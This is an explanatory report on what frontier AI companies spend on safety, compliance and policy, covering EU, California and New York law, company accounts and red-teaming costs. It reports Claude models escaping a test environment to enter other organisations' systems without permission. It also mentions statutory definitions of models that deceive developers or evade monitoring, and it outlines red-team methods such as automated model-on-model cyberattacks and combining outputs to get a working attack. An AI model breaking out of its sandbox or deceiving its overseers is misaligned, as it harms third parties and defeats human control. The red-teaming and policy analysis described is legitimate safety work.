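# What AI companies spend on safety, compliance and policy, and what they get for it

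## Safety, compliance and policy work at AI companies, and the rules behind it

Frontier developers, or frontier labs, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They pay staff and contractors to find out what their models can do, limit the harm the models cause, satisfy regulators and deal with governments. Most of this work began as voluntary practice. Since August 2025, a growing share of it has been required by law, first in the European Union and then in California, with New York to follow on 1 January 2027. It is hard to establish how much the companies spend on this work and whether it wins them customers or contracts, partly because the same test can be recorded as either a research expense or a compliance expense.

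### The functions

California's frontier AI law is a fair guide to safety, compliance and policy work at AI companies. It requires large developers to publish a document on how they approach ten topics, including risk thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, cybersecurity, incident response and internal governance. The full text is available as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation. Seven functions cover nearly all of the work at these companies, including work that no statute requires.

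- Safety research: scientists look for ways to make models behave as intended and to notice when they do not. A team might build a tool that reads a model's internal activity for signs of deception.
- Evaluation and red-teaming: an evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and red-teaming means attacking or provoking a model on purpose to find harmful behaviour before others do. Biologists might spend a week trying to coax an unreleased model into explaining how to culture a dangerous pathogen.
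- Safeguards and abuse monitoring: these limit harm from a model already in use. A filter blocks a request for malware, and an analyst closes the account that keeps sending such requests.
- Security: engineers protect the model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, for instance by cutting the number of employees who can copy them.
- Legal compliance and reporting: a lawyer decides whether last night's incident meets a statutory definition and, if it does, files the report before the deadline.
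- Outside evaluation: an organisation other than the developer tests the model or reviews the company's practices. A non-profit might get two weeks with a model before its release and write up what it found.
- Public policy: staff try to shape the rules themselves. OpenAI published a blog post backing two California auditing bills on the day the governor signed them, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported.

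Work that starts as evaluation can also become security, legal and policy work, so any division of its cost among the four categories would be somewhat arbitrary. For example, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

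### Who the laws cover

Three statutes set most of the specific duties on frontier developers, and all three sort companies mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is only a rough indicator of danger, but a company can estimate it before training starts, which it cannot do for a model's abilities.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
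|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations for the heavier duties | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold | None | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Testing by outsiders | Expected under the Code, with exceptions | Company must describe its approach | Company must describe its approach |
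| Start date | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Under Article 53, a provider that places such a model on the European market must keep technical documentation of its training and testing, give usable information to the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model is classified as having "systemic risk".

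Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. Article 55 adds duties that require substantial testing. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (roughly, red-teaming); assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties don't depend on revenue, so a start-up that exceeds the compute threshold has the same statutory duties as Google.

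The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, answers much of that question. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while companies that don't sign have to persuade the Commission by other means. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must write a safety framework (published or filed rules that set out the precautions required at each level of model risk) and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model. They must always examine four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

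The code goes further than either American statute on outside evaluation. Signatories are required to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. Both exceptions are open to interpretation. Meta declined to sign when the code was published, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

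These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August 2026. At the ceiling of 3 per cent of annual turnover, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned a different part of the Act, which covers high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and left the core of Articles 53 and 55 unchanged.

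### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

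Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model. For the lower tier, this is a short document that gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

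Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. Their transparency reports must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. They also need a channel through which certain employees can raise safety concerns anonymously, according to the bill digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Frontier developers of any size may not retaliate against those employees for legally protected disclosures.

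The definitions keep the law's reach narrow. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Most kinds of critical safety incident require that someone has already been harmed. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Under these definitions, Anthropic would probably not have had to file a report on the Claude break-ins it disclosed unless they involved such deception. That gap is partly deliberate, since late changes to the bill narrowed some incident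 categories to those that result in actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

SB 53 also does not require testing by anyone outside the company. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, and the transparency report must state the extent of their involvement. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required a yearly independent audit from 2030, with a summary sent to the Attorney General, but legislators removed that requirement, according to CalMatters' record of the drafts. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly analysis. The final penalty clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, sets that maximum per violation and lets only the Attorney General sue. It covers only large frontier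 developers, so a smaller one that doesn't publish its transparency report breaks the law but does not face this fine.

California took up AI auditing again in September 2026 with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. The first sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. The second requires a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out certain audits after that date, as Xinhua reported. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) also describes a framework for auditors, and neither account mentions a new duty on frontier developers to hire them. The governor's deadline for signing the year's bills was 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

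### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act is law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's code page, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed a negotiated rewrite on 27 March 2026 (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

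The rewrite brought the Act close to SB 53, as the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests. Much of the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows the Californian text word for word, including both thresholds and the ten framework topics. Where the two differ, New York is mostly stricter. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California's law requires a description of how the company "approaches" it. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. But New York's new article has no section on whistleblowers.

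New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it at least every two years. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. Failure to file a correct statement can cost $1,000 a day. The department divides the cost of running the scheme among the large developers. The office may also write rules with further reporting requirements, so nobody can yet calculate the full cost of the Act.

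The American fines are small relative to the companies' size. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and far less for the leading developers. If the state laws change a company's behaviour, fear of a single fine is unlikely to be the main reason. The publicity of a lawsuit from an attorney general may matter more.

### Attempts at a federal override

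The White House and members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws such as these. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress can override state laws by legislation, which lawyers call preemption, and several drafts have circulated there. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed one in June 2026 that would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block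 unsafe models* (2026). The administration has its own proposal, which AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists as not enacted.

A federal law could therefore lower or raise developers' legal burden. The Senate draft would remove some state filings, but it would also let the government block a release, which neither state law does. Under both state laws, the state may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own. A company that follows the designated rule then satisfies the state's duty to report incidents, though New York would still require a copy of the federal report.

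### The White House Accord and earlier pledges

AI companies have also made voluntary commitments in addition to their obligations under the statutes. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would test models internally and externally before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. These pledges matter for estimating costs because they led companies to set up much of their safety and compliance work before any legislature required it.

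The most prominent pledge now is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026 by Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. According to Mascellino, the companies agreed to establish four layers of control. First, internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and guard against models that hack into systems. Second, a separate internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, a committee of independent board directors receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure problems are fixed.

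The accord's promise on outside checking is stronger than the duty in SB 53 or RAISE, which only require a company to describe its approach to using third parties. But it is much less binding, because the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing, with only a vague reference to future "laws or regulations". The four layers specify who should examine a model's risks, but not how much risk is too much. They don't require a company to delay a release, publish its auditor's findings or spend any particular sum, and developers outside the six have promised nothing.

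Such a promise can become legally enforceable, however. Under both state statutes, a large developer commits a violation if it fails to comply with its own published framework. If a signatory writes the accord's external audit into its framework, skipping the audit exposes it to a civil penalty in California and, from January, in New York as well. The company can remove the requirement by amending the framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The statutes also give companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, because vague commitments are hard to breach. New York's demand for detail may weaken that incentive, depending on how the new office interprets it.

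### Incremental cost

A law's cost to a company is easy to overstate, because the company may already have been doing much of what the law requires. The useful figure is the incremental cost, which is what the company spends with the law in place minus what it would have spent without it.

Take a developer that spends $20 million a year on testing its models for dangerous capabilities and publishes the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model and covers its tests, risks and safeguards. (The sums here are invented for illustration.) Then SB 53 and RAISE arrive. The tests do not change. Even the transparency report adds little, since both laws accept a system card that contains the required information. What does change is the work around the tests:

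- someone has to check the system card against the statutory list and keep unredacted copies of anything the company blacks out for five years;
- staff have to prepare the quarterly summaries on internal use, run the anonymous reporting channel and be ready to file an incident report within 72 hours;
- lawyers have to read public statements about risk more carefully, because a materially false one is now a violation;
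- the company has to file its New York disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs.

If all this comes to $1.5 million, the company now spends $21.5 million on activities that the laws apply to. A lobbyist could truthfully quote that total, even though the laws caused only $1.5 million of it.

The subtraction depends on what the company would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe. If competition would have pushed it to cut testing to $12 million the following year, and the published framework stops it from doing so, the incremental cost is $9.5 million, most of which pays for testing rather than paperwork. For a rival that had never tested anything and now builds the same programme, the incremental cost would be the whole $21.5 million. The rival might instead write a thin framework and spend far less, because neither state sets a minimum amount of testing. It would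 have less choice in the EU, where Article 55 requires evaluation itself.

Both legislatures thought the largest companies were already doing much of the work. The findings at the start of SB 53 state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as best practice, and S. 8828 repeats the point almost verbatim. This is decent evidence, though not a measurement, that incremental costs for those companies are well below total costs. Legislators wrote the statement to justify their bills, and the same sentence describes some developers' disclosures as inconsistent and insufficient, which implies that at least some companies would have to do more.

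The calculation above leaves out opportunity cost, which is the revenue or progress a company gives up by delaying, restricting or weakening a product, such as when a filing or an unfinished assessment holds up a launch. For a fast-growing company, this loss could exceed everything in the list above.

### Why safety spending and compliance spending differ

Safety spending aims to make models less likely to cause harm. Compliance spending goes towards meeting a legal duty and being able to prove it. A biological-weapons evaluation before release is both, because it may lead the company to add a safeguard and its results go into the report that California requires. Research into how models represent deception internally is safety spending that none of the three laws specifically requires. The list of 5 per cent shareholders for New York is purely compliance, and so is the European copyright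 policy, as far as physical danger is concerned. Public policy work is usually neither, even when the people doing it argue for stricter safety rules.

Anyone who adds a company's safety budget to its compliance budget will therefore count the biological evaluation twice, unless the accountants have assigned it to only one of them. Reclassifying existing work can also change the figures. When SB 53 took effect, a developer could have relabelled its evaluation team as a compliance function. Its reported cost of regulation would have jumped, even though its total spending stayed the same and its models were no safer.

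## What company accounts, staff counts and publications show about safety budgets

None of the three laws described above requires a developer to publish what it spends on safety, and companies rarely volunteer a figure, so outsiders have to rely on documents written for other purposes. Accounts prepared for investors deserve the most trust, because a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits and regulatory action. Anthropic first filed accounts publicly on 26 October 2026 in a Form S-1, the prospectus an American company must file before offering shares to the public. It filed an amended version on 2 November.

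### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have legal duties beyond profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. An investor might want to know what that purpose costs each year, but none of the expense lines that journalists and analysts have quoted from the filing is for safety, compliance or policy.

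The lines they do quote are very broad. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reported that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and operating expenses of about $17 billion in the first half of 2026, which left an operating loss of $693 million. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, personnel $3.15 billion, and sales, marketing and partnerships $3.17 billion. These total $15.27 billion, which leaves about $1.7 billion for everything else, a category that usually includes rent, insurance and outside lawyers.

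Even if Anthropic had spent the whole remainder on safety, compliance and policy, which is very unlikely, that would be only 10 per cent of operating expenses. The true share could be higher, though, because safety researchers' salaries are presumably counted under personnel, and the computer time for their experiments under compute.

The amended filing added third-quarter results. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11,555 million in the second quarter to $16,956 million in the third, but an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs more than capacity under its long contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs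 jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that total operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion between the two quarters. With total expenses changing by $7 billion in a quarter, outsiders might not notice if a safety budget of a few hundred million dollars doubled or halved.

Anthropic's revenue over the first nine months was $33.2 billion and its operating loss was $1.26 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investor-research firm Sacra. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $18.8 billion, or about 55 per cent of operating expenses. Sacra notes that this figure covers more than answering customers' requests, so it can't be used to calculate a gross margin. For the same reason, it can't be used to separate spending on products from spending on research, let alone safety research from other research.

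Share-based pay complicates estimates of personnel costs. Anthropic reported an adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion for the first half, a margin of 10 per cent (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). That figure excludes the expense of stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions, which together came to about $2.3 billion. Anyone estimating what a safety team costs has to decide whether to count its members' shares, and because Anthropic's valuation is rising so quickly, that choice could change the total a great deal.

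Some safety costs never appear as expenses. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 per cent of nine-month revenue, according to Sacra. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, part of which Anthropic would lose if it enforced its rules perfectly. Not all of it concerns safety, since commercial terms also cover matters such as resale. Some agreements with outside evaluators also expose Anthropic to uncapped liability for certain third-party claims, Franzen found. American accounting rules generally keep a possible claim out of expenses until a loss becomes probable and the company can estimate it.

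The amended risk factors also point to future costs. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Rijo, meeting that definition would trigger extra safety rules. The quarters reported so far are a poor guide to what those rules would cost.

The lack of a safety line in a company's accounts isn't evidence of low spending. Companies write prospectuses to sell shares, and large voluntary costs don't help to sell them. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded after a close reading that Anthropic was playing down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to pay real costs for safety. Yet Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, counted 94 pages of risk factors in the filing. Securities law gives Anthropic a strong reason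 to warn investors about risks, but much less reason to itemise what it spends on reducing them.

### How safety costs disappear into other lines

Companies can group expenses by what they bought, such as labour or computing, or by what it was for, such as research or running the product. The lines quoted from Anthropic's filing mostly follow the first method. Many technology companies use the second, with lines for cost of revenue (the cost of delivering the product to customers), research and development, sales and marketing, and general administration. Neither method shows safety work separately, and the two methods put it under different lines. The table shows where typical items would probably go.

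| Item | Grouped by what the company bought | Grouped by purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher's salary | Personnel | Research and development |
| Computer time for red-teaming a model before release | Compute and infrastructure | Research and development |
| Filter that checks every customer request | Compute and infrastructure | Cost of revenue |
| Analyst who closes abusive accounts | Personnel | Cost of revenue or administration |
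| Outside evaluator's fee | Other expenses | Research and development or administration |
| Lawyer who files incident reports | Personnel | Administration |
| Outside lobbying firm | Other expenses | Administration |

A company's finance staff could calculate total safety spending if they tagged each item when they recorded it, but an outsider cannot calculate it from the published line items alone.

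### OpenAI and SpaceX

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion because of charges below the operating line that typically come from revaluing financial instruments as a company's valuation changes. OpenAI paid close to half of its costs to Microsoft, which supplies its computing and owns part of it.

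Those headline figures don't list an amount for safety. For scale, one per cent of OpenAI's 2025 costs would be $340 million, which would pay for a very large research programme but is less than the rounding in many press reports of the company's finances. Anthropic is difficult to compare with OpenAI because its 2025 revenue was only $4.6 billion, according to Parekh, and the published figures use different cost categories. The same request filter would probably be counted under cost of revenue at OpenAI and under compute at Anthropic.

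The accounts show even less about xAI, which develops the Grok models and is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors cite one AI item from SpaceX's 2026 prospectus, a contract with xAI's competitor Anthropic. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for compute capacity in two data-centre clusters. The agreement runs to May 2029, and either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice. These payments don't show how much xAI spends on testing Grok.

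Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing that agreement as a material contract. Information is material if a reasonable investor would find it important. Each company makes the first judgement, and the results vary widely. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, announced a multi-year deal with Anthropic that press reports put at about $6.8 billion, yet Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of Anthropic in CoreWeave's 2026 regulatory filings. If a company can leave a contract of that size out of its filings, it can also leave out an alignment team's budget. That would change if investors came to see safety spending as important to a company's value, or if regulators asked companies to disclose it.

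### Research computing and OpenAI's 20 per cent promise

Computing is the largest cost at these companies, so a breakdown of it by project would be more informative than any salary figure. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about 10 per cent went on the final training runs of released models. The other 90 per cent paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and other work. It presumably includes safety experiments, but the estimate has no separate figure for them.

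Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed research computing separately in their stock-market filings. Final training runs took about 23 per cent of research computing at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. Prospectuses can therefore give more detail about computing than the totals quoted from Anthropic's. To work out how much research computing went to safety, however, a company would have to label its own experiments, and some serve several purposes at once.

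OpenAI made the best-known attempt to set a safety budget in advance. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had become a lower priority than products. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. These accounts come largely from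 people who had left or were unhappy, but OpenAI never published figures that contradict them.

The wording would have made the promise hard to enforce even at a company determined to keep it. The 20 per cent applied only to computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the announcement gave no yearly schedule. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by then, the promise covered 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company was using 1,000 units a year by 2026, those 5 units would be 0.5 per cent of its computing, and OpenAI could still say it had kept the promise.

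A safety team's share of computing also depends on whether it is measured in dollars or operations. Denain and Wu warn that a dollar of research computing often buys fewer arithmetic operations than a dollar spent on a final training run, because chips sit idle between experiments and while staff fix failed jobs. A safety team with 20 per cent of the computing budget might therefore run much less than 20 per cent of the company's operations. For outsiders to check a company's promise, the company would need to state the unit, the total from which the share is calculated and the period covered, and someone would have to report the result.

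### Staff counts

Companies rarely publish the size of their safety teams, and the accounts that include Anthropic's $3.15 billion for personnel don't split it by team. Most headcount figures come from former employees or from people searching professional networking sites. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that roughly 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) and that about 16 remained. His report is useful because he knew the teams, but it is one person's count under one person's definition, and OpenAI employed many others on abuse monitoring, security and model behaviour.

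Safety staff are hard to count, mostly because it is unclear which jobs qualify as safety work. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may belong to a product team, and a "safety" group may spend half its week on customer complaints. Contractors who label harmful text usually don't appear in employee counts. When a company dissolves a safety team and spreads its members across other groups, as OpenAI did, the count falls at once, but the amount of safety work may fall, stay the same or grow.

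Headcount also becomes a less reliable measure of research spending as AI agents take over more of the work. According to Sacra, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched biological data for 21 hours, using 210 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Those tokens would cost $10,500 at $50 per million, the list price for output from Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model. A safety team could run a similar search without hiring anyone, and the cost would appear under compute.

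### The safety share of published research

Outsiders can at least count the research that companies publish. In January 2026, Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tried to measure how much of three developers' published research is about safety. Finke's program collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (going back to 2016), 86 from Anthropic's (going back to 2021) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which started in 2023. Google's Gemini 3 Flash model then estimated, from the title alone, the probability that each work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share had changed over time.

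Anthropic's share fell clearly, although many people in the field regard it as the most safety-minded of the three companies. OpenAI's share rose, and Google DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation rested mostly on its output around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent publications might rank it equal to OpenAI.

Finke acknowledged the method's weaknesses. It counts a blog post on a company's front page and a paper in an index as one unit each, and a year's work by twenty people the same as a short note. Anthropic's decline might mean only that its product teams had started to publish more. In a cross-post on a discussion forum, Finke warned that the study accurately measures something with a doubtful connection to the quantity of interest, and noted that the confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. The small samples are a serious problem.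 OpenAI's fifty-nine posts over ten years average about six a year, so one extra safety post would move a typical year's share by more than ten percentage points.

Readers of the cross-post found further problems. One pointed out that the program had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety work. This omission lowers Anthropic's measured safety share, and it could also have produced some of the decline if safety posts moved to that blog over time. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science that has little to do with its Gemini models, which makes its safety share look low.

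The same reader's more basic objection was that developers publish very little of the work that makes their best models more capable, so publications don't show what fraction of work on frontier language models concerns safety. Finke wondered whether successful results would come out after six months or so, and the reader replied that they rarely do. Because safety papers reveal fewer commercial secrets, safety's share of published papers probably overstates its share of research on frontier models at all three companies, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

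I would not use the study to rank the companies' budgets, then, and neither, on the whole, does its author.

 

### Where "a few per cent" comes from

No published accounts support or refute the common claim that safety takes a few per cent of an AI company's costs. *Private Company Research Note*, an anonymous analysis from before Anthropic's filing, illustrates how such cost breakdowns arise. It grades its figures from A, for facts that Anthropic or a partner disclosed, to E, for the author's own estimates, and it gives its breakdown of Anthropic's operating costs an E. People who repeat such figures tend to leave out the grade.

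A similar figure has a traceable source, but it is about research papers, not company spending. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers wrote in the journal *Science* in 2024 that an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were on safety. The estimate covers the whole field, including universities.

An estimate based on staff spending can also come to a few per cent. If a tenth of Anthropic's personnel spending in the first half of 2026 went to safety teams, that would be $315 million, or 1.9 per cent of operating expenses. The tenth is a guess, and the calculation leaves out all the computing those teams used. If they also used 5 per cent of the compute and infrastructure budget, which is another guess, the total would be about $760 million, or 4.5 per cent. The filing's totals are compatible with either figure, and with figures well outside that range.

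### What to count as safety

Even with better disclosure, people would disagree about what counts as safety spending. The table uses a hypothetical developer with operating expenses of $10 billion a year. It starts with the work that almost everyone would call safety and adds one category at a time.

| Category added | Cost | Running total | Share of expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research, evaluation and red-teaming | $150 million | $150 million | 1.5% |
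| Safeguards and abuse monitoring | $200 million | $350 million | 3.5% |
| Security | $250 million | $600 million | 6% |
| Alignment training that also improves the product | $600 million | $1.2 billion | 12% |

A critic could truthfully say that the developer spends 1.5 per cent on safety, and its press office could truthfully say 12 per cent, an eightfold difference with no change in the company's spending.

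The last row is the most contested. Developers train models on human judgements of good and bad answers, which teaches a model both to refuse a request for a nerve agent and to write a more helpful email. This training could be counted as safety spending on the grounds that a model without it would be more dangerous, or left out on the grounds that the company would have paid for most of it anyway, because customers don't want a model that ignores instructions. Security raises the same problem, since stolen model weights endanger the public and also help competitors.

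One way to decide what counts is to apply the incremental test used earlier for the cost of laws, and include only what the company would not have spent for the sake of its product alone. This removes most of the last row and probably much of the security budget. But if researchers discover a safety technique that makes models more useful, every developer will adopt it for commercial reasons, and measured safety spending will fall just as models become safer. Publishing each row separately would avoid having to choose a single definition and let readers add up the rows they accept.

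## How red-teaming is done and what it costs

Companies don't list testing separately in their accounts, so outsiders have to estimate its cost from who tested a model, for how long and with what. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, has enough detail for a first attempt. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted users can use Mythos, which blocks fewer requests in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic ran most of the tests and chose what to report, though it included some unflattering results. For instance, without the extra instructions it gets in Anthropic's chat product, Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests safely slightly less often than several earlier Claude models.

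### From a late training version to release

Anthropic starts from a list of feared outcomes, which it keeps in its Responsible Scaling Policy and in a compliance framework written for SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Each outcome has at least one threshold. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Other thresholds cover cyberattacks, models that act against their developer's wishes and models that dramatically speed up AI research.

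Staff then test several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. One is a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Testing early saves time, but the biology and chemistry experts mostly judged versions that were similar to the released model, but not identical. The model's training data runs to June 2026, so Anthropic had about three months at most to finish training it, test it and decide on its release.

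Automated tests cover the most cases. Anthropic sent the model harmful and harmless requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. To test longer conversations, its policy experts described a user with bad intentions, and an older Claude model played that user. To test the cyber safeguards, Anthropic let an unrestricted model attack Fable in a sealed environment. The attacker could make up to 400 calls per session and, when Fable blocked it, could go back to an earlier point and try something else. Software then checked whether the attack had succeeded.

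For biology and chemistry, Anthropic also used panels of specialists, who worked through attack scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0, which shows that a small panel's verdict can depend heavily on its members. In a separate 16-hour exercise, a harmless stand-in for weapons work, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models to design a defence for crops against an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists', so the model seems to have made up for much of the expertise the generalists lacked.

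Two contractors tested the cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers got no complete working attack from Fable alone, but in four sessions they got one by combining Fable's answers with a weaker model's work. The other firm, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, had access to the model for 10 business days to judge how far it could automate AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores and an interview with an employee, and ran only a few tests of its own.

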